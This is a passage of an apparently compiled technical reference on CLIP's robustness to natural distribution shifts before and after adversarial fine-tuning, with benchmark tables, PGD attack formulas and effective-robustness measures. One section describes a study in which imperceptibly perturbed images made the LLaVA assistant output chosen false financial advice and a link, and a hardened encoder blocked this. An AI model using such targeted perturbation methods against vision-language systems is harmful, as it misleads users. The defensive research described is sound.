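# Robustness of CLIP to natural distribution shift after adversarial fine-tuning

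## CLIP, shifted test sets and adversarial fine-tuning

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI published in 2021. It can sort images into categories for which it had no labelled training examples. It also keeps more of its accuracy than earlier image classifiers when the type of image changes, for example from photographs to sketches or paintings. Researchers call this a natural distribution shift because the new images come from a different source and were not computed to fool a model. However, an attacker who changes each pixel by a barely visible amount can make CLIP misclassify almost every image. The usual remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains CLIP's image encoder further on images that are attacked during that training.

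Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how much of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts survives adversarial fine-tuning. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small CLIP model before and after adversarial fine-tuning with a method called PMG-AFT. On unattacked photographs from ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, accuracy rose slightly, from 59.75% to 61.74%. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it fell from 65.10% to 59.94%. The gap was wider in *Robust CLIP*, where Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a larger CLIP model with another adversarial method, TeCoA. ImageNet accuracy barely changed (74.9% to 75.2%), while ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 87.9% to 74.3%.

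### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings after each is scaled to length one. A high value means that the text fits the picture.

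Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using a contrastive loss. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes all N × N similarities between images and texts, and training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Their batch size was 32,768, so the model compared each image with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

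Classification reuses this matching ability. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds each sentence once. If *f* is the image encoder, *g* the text encoder and *t*ₖ the sentence for class *k*, the predicted class for an image *x* is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies class names but no training images. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

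The choice of sentences, known as prompts, affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has both construction cranes and the birds), and captions on the web are seldom single words. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 different prompts. The same model, a Vision Transformer known as ViT-B/32, scores 59.75% on ImageNet in Xing and colleagues' paper and 63.35% in *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026). The gap is probably due to different prompts, since Xing and colleagues use a single template. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and it is safer to compare the original and hardened models within one paper.

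### Five shifted test sets

Most of the evidence on natural shifts comes from five test sets. All five consist of new images, whereas researchers create synthetic shifts by adding noise, blur or an adversarial perturbation to existing test images. The table combines descriptions from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) with the class and image counts in the supplement to *Finetune Like You Pretrain*.

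| Test set | Content | Classes | Main change from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by a repeat of ImageNet's own procedure | 1,000, all from ImageNet | Sampling and crowdsourcing |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions | 200, all from ImageNet | Texture and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white drawings | 1,000, all from ImageNet | Medium; no colour |
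| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200, all from ImageNet | Difficulty for a standard model |
| ObjectNet | About 50,000 photographs of unusually arranged objects | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Pose, viewpoint, background |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the five test sets, but standard models still do much worse on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced it, reports accuracy drops of 11 to 14 points across a broad range of models, even though the test set's makers closely followed the original collection process. The ranking of the models hardly changed. According to Fang and colleagues, the CLIP models lose only about 6 points.

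The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are much less like photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R with the stated aim of showing ImageNet objects with different textures and styles. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the set emphasises shape over texture. An embroidered dog provides little useful information to a classifier that identifies dogs mostly by fur, and a pencil outline provides even less.

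ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes them as unmodified real-world images with unusual appearances, viewpoints or backgrounds. They are called "natural adversarial examples", but "adversarial" refers only to how they were selected. Selecting images this way disturbs the otherwise regular relationship between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on the shifted set, so Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots.

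The name also affects summary scores. Chopra and colleagues give the original CLIP an "average adversarial" accuracy of 8.82%, although their attack reduces its accuracy to essentially zero on every test set. The average is higher because it combines three zeros with CLIP's 35.30% accuracy on *unattacked* images from ImageNet-A and a related set, ImageNet-A-Plus. In what follows, ImageNet-A counts as a natural shift, and "adversarial accuracy" refers only to accuracy on images that an attacker has perturbed.

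ObjectNet's labels make evaluation difficult. The dataset consists of crowd workers' photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but only 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's. An evaluator has to decide which classes to include and what to call them. CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet rose 2.3 points when Radford and colleagues built the classifier from ObjectNet's own class names instead of using ImageNet's names and pooling predictions where necessary.

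The number of classes affects the other sets as well. A classifier for ImageNet-R chooses among 200 names and one for ImageNet among 1,000, so CLIP's 65.10% on renditions against 59.75% on photographs is not evidence that renditions are easier for it to classify. Radford and colleagues account for this by comparing each shifted set with the matching subset of ImageNet classes. Over seven natural shifts (these five and two sets of video frames), they found that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet's own validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models shrink the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Adversarial fine-tuning could reduce this robustness, which is formally measured as effective robustness, the accuracy on a shifted set beyond what ImageNet accuracy would predict.

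### Attacks within a pixel budget

An adversarial attack on a classifier starts from an image *x* with its correct label *y* and looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the classifier's loss *L* as large as possible. "Small" needs a definition, and the common one bounds every pixel separately:

$$\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The max-norm on the right is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to four levels. Schlarmann and colleagues call perturbations of 2/255 completely imperceptible; at 4/255, an attentive user might notice something.

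Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps. At each step the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed step size η in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has strayed outside the budget, the projection Π puts it back on the boundary:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(t)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)$$

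Chopra and colleagues train with ten such steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. Four steps in a constant direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget, so the attack has some steps left to change direction. Xing and colleagues train with two steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255, an attack that is far weaker and takes far less computation.

The strength of the attack also matters in testing, because adversarial accuracy measures only how often a particular attack fails. The usual safeguard is AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines several attacks, including an improved PGD (APGD) that adjusts its own step size, so the tester has no settings to tune. In Xing and colleagues' results, a model hardened with TGA-ZSR kept an average accuracy of 37.93% over 14 datasets under PGD with a budget of 1/255. With the same budget, AutoAttack found perturbations that PGD had missed and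 reduced the accuracy to 0.07%.

Papers that report AutoAttack results may run different parts of the suite. Schlarmann and colleagues run the first two of its attacks, with 100 iterations each, and Chopra and colleagues run one. Leaving out attacks can only raise the reported accuracy or leave it unchanged, so their figures are best read as upper limits on what the full suite would give.

Every test set now yields two numbers per model. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the images as they are, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy after an attack within a stated budget. For the model in the opening example, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, Xing and colleagues report:

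| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.75% | 1.14% | 65.10% | 6.32% |
| After PMG-AFT | 61.74% | 39.42% | 59.94% | 40.95% |

On ImageNet-R, adversarial fine-tuning raises CLIP's accuracy by almost 35 points on attacked images and lowers it by about 5 points on clean ones. The robustness that made CLIP notable in 2021 was measured on clean images. A paper that reports only attacked images could truthfully claim that robustness "transfers" to ImageNet-R, but it would omit the loss on clean images.

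### Training against the attack

Adversarial fine-tuning puts the attack inside the training loop. With φ for the weights of the image encoder and *n* training images, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the encoder's current weights for each batch, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Each batch needs a fresh attack because perturbations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. The text encoder is normally frozen, so the class sentences keep their embeddings and only the image embeddings change. Some methods use a loss *L* that rewards the correct class label, while others use one that rewards an embedding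 close to the one the original CLIP produced.

Adversarial fine-tuning takes much less compute than training CLIP from scratch. Schlarmann and colleagues used two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, and estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for the original training.

The original CLIP is a zero-shot classifier on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, whereas the adversarially fine-tuned model has trained on ImageNet photographs, often with their labels, but usually on none of the sketches or renditions. Xing and colleagues suspect that their PMG-AFT model beats the original on clean ImageNet images because it has to some degree memorised that distribution. If they are right, the small gain on photographs could be hiding damage that appears on the shifted sets.

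### One encoder in many systems

CLIP's image encoder is used mainly as a component of larger systems, rather than to classify ImageNet photographs. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, both connect CLIP's frozen ViT-L/14 encoder to a language model, and an attack on the encoder carries over to the whole system. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, including false financial advice and a link to a website, by perturbing 25 images for each sentence. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time at budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. When they replaced it with encoders adversarially fine-tuned at 4/255, without retraining the rest of LLaVA, the attack never succeeded at either budget.

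That is a strong argument for hardening the encoder once and reusing it everywhere, but any damage from the hardening also carries over to every system built on the encoder. With the TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's score for captioning unattacked photographs fell from 115.5 to 88.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, and its accuracy on a visual question-answering benchmark fell from 74.5% to 63.2%. In zero-shot classification, the same encoder's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models and from 62.6% to 22.5% on satellite images. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would miss these losses, because the encoder gained 0.3 points there.

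These losses could have several causes. LLaVA's language model had adapted to the original encoder's embeddings, so any change to them may hurt performance. The tests on car models and satellite scenes also introduce new classes as well as new images. The shifted versions of ImageNet better isolate the effect of changing the images, because most of them keep ImageNet's classes and none of them require a language model.

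## Measuring robustness beyond ImageNet accuracy

When a model's accuracy on sketches falls after retraining, the model may have become a worse classifier in general, or it may have lost something specific to sketches. Accuracy on sketches alone isn't enough to distinguish the two, because accuracy on shifted images tends to rise and fall with accuracy on ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is a point better on shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two test sets, while the first model's drops only 5. Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust, and they use effective robustness to make that precise.

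### The line that standard models follow

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. As a baseline they took the 78 "standard" models, whose makers had used only the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and no technique aimed at robustness. Suppose that each model is a point on a chart, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the vertical one. The points lie close to a straight line, provided that both axes use the logit scale:

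$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This scale stretches the two ends of the accuracy range. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, whereas going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. Some stretching is needed because accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would eventually run off the chart. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best fits. With a fitted slope *b*₁ and intercept *b*₀, the baseline function β predicts the shifted accuracy of a standard model from its ImageNet accuracy *x*:

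$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(b_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b_0\big)$$

The fit is very tight for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and good for ObjectNet (0.95). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) reports an r² of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 with 219 models, using the closely related probit scale.

Miller and colleagues also tried to move models off the line. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, they varied model size, regularisation, the optimiser and the length of training, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its size. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the same line. Taori and colleagues saw the same on ImageNet-V2 when they shrank the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32. A badly trained model is therefore not necessarily less robust by this measure, which makes the measure suitable for judging an encoder that has lost some accuracy everywhere.

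The linear trend is an empirical regularity, and some shifts do not show it. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution do worse on the shifted one. The trend therefore has to be fitted separately for each test set, and for some test sets a fit is not useful.

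### Effective and relative robustness

For a model *f* with ImageNet accuracy acc₁ and shifted accuracy acc₂, effective robustness ρ is the height above the line, measured in accuracy points:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A standard model has a ρ of about zero. Relative robustness τ is simpler. If *f*′ is the model after some intervention, such as fine-tuning, and *f* is the model before it, then

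$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

τ is the change in accuracy on the shifted set, calculated without the line. It is the relevant measure for a user who only wants sketches classified correctly, but determining whether fine-tuning damaged robustness in particular also requires ρ.

Effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) can move in opposite directions. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet models on video frames, where a model gets credit only if it classifies every frame in a group of similar neighbouring frames correctly. On one such dataset, the models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, meaning they did better than their accuracy on single frames would predict. Yet the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5 points, so on average they still got fewer videos right than an ordinary ResNet-50.

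The same testbed includes a milder case. A ResNet-50 trained against attacks of 4/255 reaches 62.4% on ImageNet, nearly 14 points below the standard version, but its ρ on ImageNet-V2 is +0.5, against −0.8 for the standard one. Its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is lower by roughly as much as the line predicts, so it loses relative robustness but not effective robustness.

Showing the opposite case requires a line with known coefficients. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) fitted one to the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, using each model's average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Its slope is 0.76 and its intercept −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99. They also report that ordinary fine-tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32, pretrained on the public LAION-400M dataset, from 60% to 76%, while its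 shifted average stayed at 48%, so its τ is zero. But the line predicts a shifted average of 23.5% at 60% ImageNet accuracy and 35.1% at 76%, so ρ falls from about 24 points to 13.

Adversarial training can also raise both ρ and τ. One ImageNet model in the 2020 testbed, which combined PGD training with layers that denoise its internal features, had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7 on ImageNet-R. This result may not carry over to CLIP, because CLIP starts with a great deal of effective robustness to lose and an ImageNet model starts with none. Adversarial accuracy is not a substitute for measuring effective robustness, since the two had almost no correlation on ImageNet-V2 across the non-standard models (r = −0.05).

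### Zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet-101

OpenAI's researchers showed CLIP's effective robustness without fitting a line by comparing their best zero-shot model, a large Vision Transformer, with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. The CLIP figures below come from the original CLIP paper, and the ResNet-101 figures come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

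| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | 74.5 |

For two models *f* and *g*, the difference in effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)-\rho(g)=\big[\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\mathrm{acc}_2(g)\big]-\big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(g))\big]$$

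When the two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, β has the same value for both, so the second bracket is zero whatever the slope and intercept. The last column of the table is therefore the difference in ρ between the two models. It is close to CLIP's own ρ only if the ResNet-101 lies close to the line. This seems to be true on ImageNet-V2, since the testbed of Taori and colleagues contains a ResNet-101 with 76.2% ImageNet accuracy that lies just 0.08 points above the line.

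As a check across all five sets, the line from Crabbé and colleagues predicts an average shifted accuracy of 35.3% for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 averages 32.5%, slightly below the prediction. CLIP averages 73.7%, so its ρ is about 38 points.

The ImageNet-A row overstates CLIP's general advantage over the ResNet-101. That set consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the ResNet-101 is only slightly more accurate, so it gets most of them wrong too. The ImageNet-V2 row is the most conservative of the five comparisons, with CLIP closing about half of the gap.

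The TeCoA encoder introduced at the start of this reference has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the original CLIP, so nearly all of its 13.6-point loss on ImageNet-R is a loss of effective robustness.

### The logit gap, for papers without a fitted line

Most papers on adversarial fine-tuning publish accuracies but no β, and their models seldom match so neatly. For those cases this reference uses a rough substitute, the logit gap:

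$$G(f)=\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2(f))-\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

This calculation is the reference's own, based on published accuracies, and the papers do not report it. It treats the line as having a slope of 1. The change in *G* between the original and fine-tuned models is what matters, because any constant offset, including the true line's intercept, cancels out.

In the other example from the opening, ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.75% to 61.74%, while ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 65.10% to 59.94%. The logit gap fell by 0.30, from +0.23 to −0.08, which is roughly the distance between 50% and 57.5% on the logit scale.

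A slope of 1 is probably too steep. The only fitted slope on the logit scale in the sources used here is 0.76, from Crabbé and colleagues, and it applies to the average of five test sets; they give no slopes for the individual sets. With a slope of 0.76, the fall in the example is 0.28, so the assumption makes little difference when ImageNet accuracy barely changes. It matters more when ImageNet accuracy falls a lot. If an encoder drops from 75% to 55% on ImageNet and moves exactly along a line with slope 0.76, its effective robustness is unchanged, but its logit gap *rises* by 0.22. Changes in the logit gap therefore make models that lose a lot of ImageNet accuracy look more robust than they are, so a fall in the gap is stronger evidence of lost robustness for these models. Models that gain ImageNet accuracy look less robust than they are.

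Class counts are another source of error. Taori and colleagues plot accuracy on the matching subset of ImageNet classes on the horizontal axis, but fine-tuning papers usually report the 1,000-class figure. This partly explains why the large CLIP model has a logit gap of +0.92 on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes, and −0.75 on ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000, so the two gaps should not be compared. Comparing changes on a single test set is safer but still imperfect, because fine-tuning could improve the 1,000-way choice more than the 200-way one. Taori and colleagues also redrew their charts with full ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, and their findings held.

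A single straight line does not fit the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to the 0.5% expected by chance on ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two line segments that meet at the ResNet-50. A logit gap ignores this bend, so plain accuracies are better for ImageNet-A.

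Changing the prompts can change the logit gap even when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP's handwritten prompts with ones found by an automatic search that swaps words to reduce the classification loss. For a ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.40% to 65.16% and ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 69.29% to 68.10%, which lowers the logit gap by 0.13. The two models being compared therefore need the same prompts, even within one paper.

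### Where CLIP's effective robustness comes from

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet classifier in many ways, any of which might explain its position above the line. Fang and colleagues tested five candidates: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language during training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Size was the easiest to rule out, because randomly shrinking a training set moves a model along the line rather than off it.

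ImageNet-Captions was built to isolate the effect of language, which required images with both captions and class labels. It pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with the titles, descriptions and tags that users wrote for them on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that much of ImageNet originally came from. In 94% of cases, the text includes the name of the image's class. A CLIP model was trained on this dataset with the contrastive loss, alongside an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images. The CLIP model fell roughly on the line of the ImageNet classifiers, so captions and a contrastive loss had given it no noticeable effective robustness.

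Fang and colleagues then removed language from YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned web images that does produce robust CLIP models. They pretrained an encoder on the images alone, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as labels, without using a language model. The resulting model had similar accuracy to one trained with CLIP. When the images were the same, training with language made models no more robust than training with labels. They concluded that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that language helps indirectly, by making it possible to train on such images without consistent labelling.

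Accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues published later show the pattern clearly. The four models below are CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, each pretrained on different data. The last two columns come from applying the line with slope 0.76 to the published figures.

| Pretraining data | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
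| ImageNet-Captions | 28% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| YFCC-15M | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| CC-12M (web images) | 36% | 27% | 13% | 14 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |

CC-12M is smaller than YFCC-15M and yields about twice the effective robustness, which again speaks against size as the explanation.

Using ImageNet as the reference point also favors models trained on broader web data. Crabbé and colleagues mention an analysis by Shi and colleagues (2023), who added YFCC-15M as a second source distribution alongside ImageNet and found that none of the models they examined, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Effective robustness as defined above is thus robustness relative to models trained on ImageNet. It is still a reasonable measure for a report on ImageNet's shifted versions, but it doesn't show that CLIP is better at handling images unlike anything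 in its own training set.

"Diverse data" is still a vague explanation. A model might learn from varied photographs to recognise objects in any style, or it might do well on sketches because it has seen many sketches. Earlier work removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that such pruning leaves other sketches and paintings in place. It found that at least 6.4% of the images in one pruned dataset of 187 million, some 11 million, were still renditions.

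They therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on part of these labels, and set the thresholds for 98% precision. Applying the classifiers to a deduplicated version of LAION-400M produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on sets of equal size. The natural column in the table averages five test sets of mostly natural images, including ImageNet. The rendition column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art and drawings from the DomainNet benchmark.

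| Training set (57 million images) | Natural | Rendition |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data cuts accuracy on renditions to barely more than half, but hardly changes accuracy on natural images. The test sets are also mixed. ImageNet-R, for instance, includes some images that are closer to photographs. On cleaned versions of the test sets the gap is wider, and accuracy is 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with them.

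Effective robustness splits in the same way. The model trained on natural images alone matched the effective robustness of CLIP models trained on the full mixture on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but had much less than they did on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so there is some transfer between styles. But most of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch seems to come from training on images in the same style.

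These models were trained at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's, and OpenAI has never released its training data, so applying the result to the original CLIP is an inference. It is reasonable because leaving out renditions reduced accuracy by a steady proportion for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R reflects the amount of creative content in its training data.

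This changes what a drop in accuracy on each test set probably means after adversarial fine-tuning. At their default thresholds, the classifiers of Mayilvahanan and colleagues marked about 14% of the web images as renditions, but only about 1% of ImageNet's training images. Further training on ImageNet therefore includes very few drawings or paintings, so a drop on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch may largely be forgetting. That explanation fits less well on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, where CLIP's effective robustness did not depend on renditions. Results for individual test sets are more informative than an average over all five, which would combine drops that may have different causes.

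## How ordinary fine-tuning erodes CLIP's robustness

Adversarial fine-tuning trains CLIP's encoder on attacked images, and those images usually come from ImageNet, which contains very few drawings or paintings. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet leaves out the attack, so it shows how much robustness CLIP loses just from further training on ImageNet photographs.

### A new classifier on an unchanged encoder

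In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested a mild form of fine-tuning. They kept the image encoder of their best model unchanged and replaced the classifier built from class names with a logistic regression fitted to ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they compared to about three years of progress on the benchmark. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but it fell on the other four shifted sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-V2 is the set most like ImageNet, so accuracy improved only on images similar to the training set.

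The researchers also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. With 16 images per class, the new classifier had about the same ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot CLIP but was less accurate on shifted images. Fitting to even this small amount of ImageNet data therefore reduced effective robustness.

These losses must come from a change in how the classifier used the embeddings, because the encoder produced the same embedding of every sketch before and after training. Training on ImageNet labels rewards any feature that separates the classes in ImageNet's photographs, including features that don't help with other kinds of image. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility but said they had no confident answer.

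### Retraining the whole encoder

Most fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Before any averaging, they measured what fine-tuning alone had done. Their standard recipe makes ten passes over ImageNet and minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. These are their results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model:

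| Test set | Original CLIP | New classifier only | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Most of the ImageNet gain is possible without changing the encoder. Fine-tuning the whole model adds one more point on ImageNet but lowers the average on the shifted sets by another four. The smaller ViT-B/16 similarly gains 1.4 points on ImageNet and loses 3.4 on the shifted sets.

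The largest loss is on ImageNet-A. Both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of photographs, so forgetting how to recognise drawings can't explain the drop on either. One possible reason for the ImageNet-A drop is that the dataset contains photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got wrong. An encoder trained on the same labels may learn some of the same misleading cues and so fail on some of the same images.

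Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned other large models. ALIGN and BASIC resemble CLIP but have different training data, and the ViT-H/14 was trained on JFT-300M, a large set of labelled images without captions. The last column of the next table shows the results of applying the fitted line from the previous section to the published accuracies.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness (points) |
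|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% → 81.3% | 58.1% → 53.8% | 29 → 13 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6% → 86.2% | 73.3% → 68.6% | 38 → 21 |
| ALIGN | 76.4% → 88.2% | 74.6% → 75.0% | 39 → 24 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9% → 85.4% | 65.3% → 69.8% | 33 → 23 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% → 87.5% | 84.1% → 76.3% | 37 → 27 |

Effective robustness falls by 10 to 17 points in every row. For ALIGN and the JFT model, accuracy on shifted images rises, but by much less than the line predicts for such a large gain on ImageNet. The exact effective robustness after fine-tuning is uncertain because it depends on whether the line holds at ImageNet accuracies above 80%.

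Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy under a shift. The same paper also tests CLIP on satellite images, with a shift in both place and time. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 28.0% of the unshifted test images correctly, and 23.8% in the worst region of the shifted set. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 73.3% and 46.0%. CLIP had much less accuracy to lose on these images than on ImageNet-R, where it started at 89%.

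### The feature-distortion argument

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues offered an explanation for why retraining a whole network can do more harm than fitting a new classifier. They argued that fine-tuning distorts features that pretraining had already got right. The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified network with two linear layers. A matrix *B* turns an image *x* into features *Bx*, and a vector *w*, called the head, turns the features into a prediction *w*·*Bx*. If *r*ᵢ is the error on training image *i* (the prediction minus the correct value), one step of training on squared error with step size η changes the features by

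$$\Delta B=-\eta\sum_i r_i\,w\,x_i^{\top}$$

Suppose *B* produces good features at the start but the head is random, as it often is when a network moves to a new task. The errors *r*ᵢ are then large, so the first updates to *B* are also large. These updates change good features to compensate for a bad head.

The formula also shows which features move. For a direction *u* in image space, the change is

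$$\Delta B\,u=-\eta\sum_i r_i\,w\,(x_i\cdot u)$$

If a direction *u* is perpendicular to every training image, each product *x*ᵢ·*u* is zero and the features in that direction do not change. Training therefore changes the features only in directions the training images span. Meanwhile, the head adjusts to the changed features.

A shifted image contains a part *p* that resembles the training images and a part *u* that they lack. With *B*′ and *w*′ for the weights after training, its prediction is

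$$w'\cdot B'p+w'\cdot Bu$$

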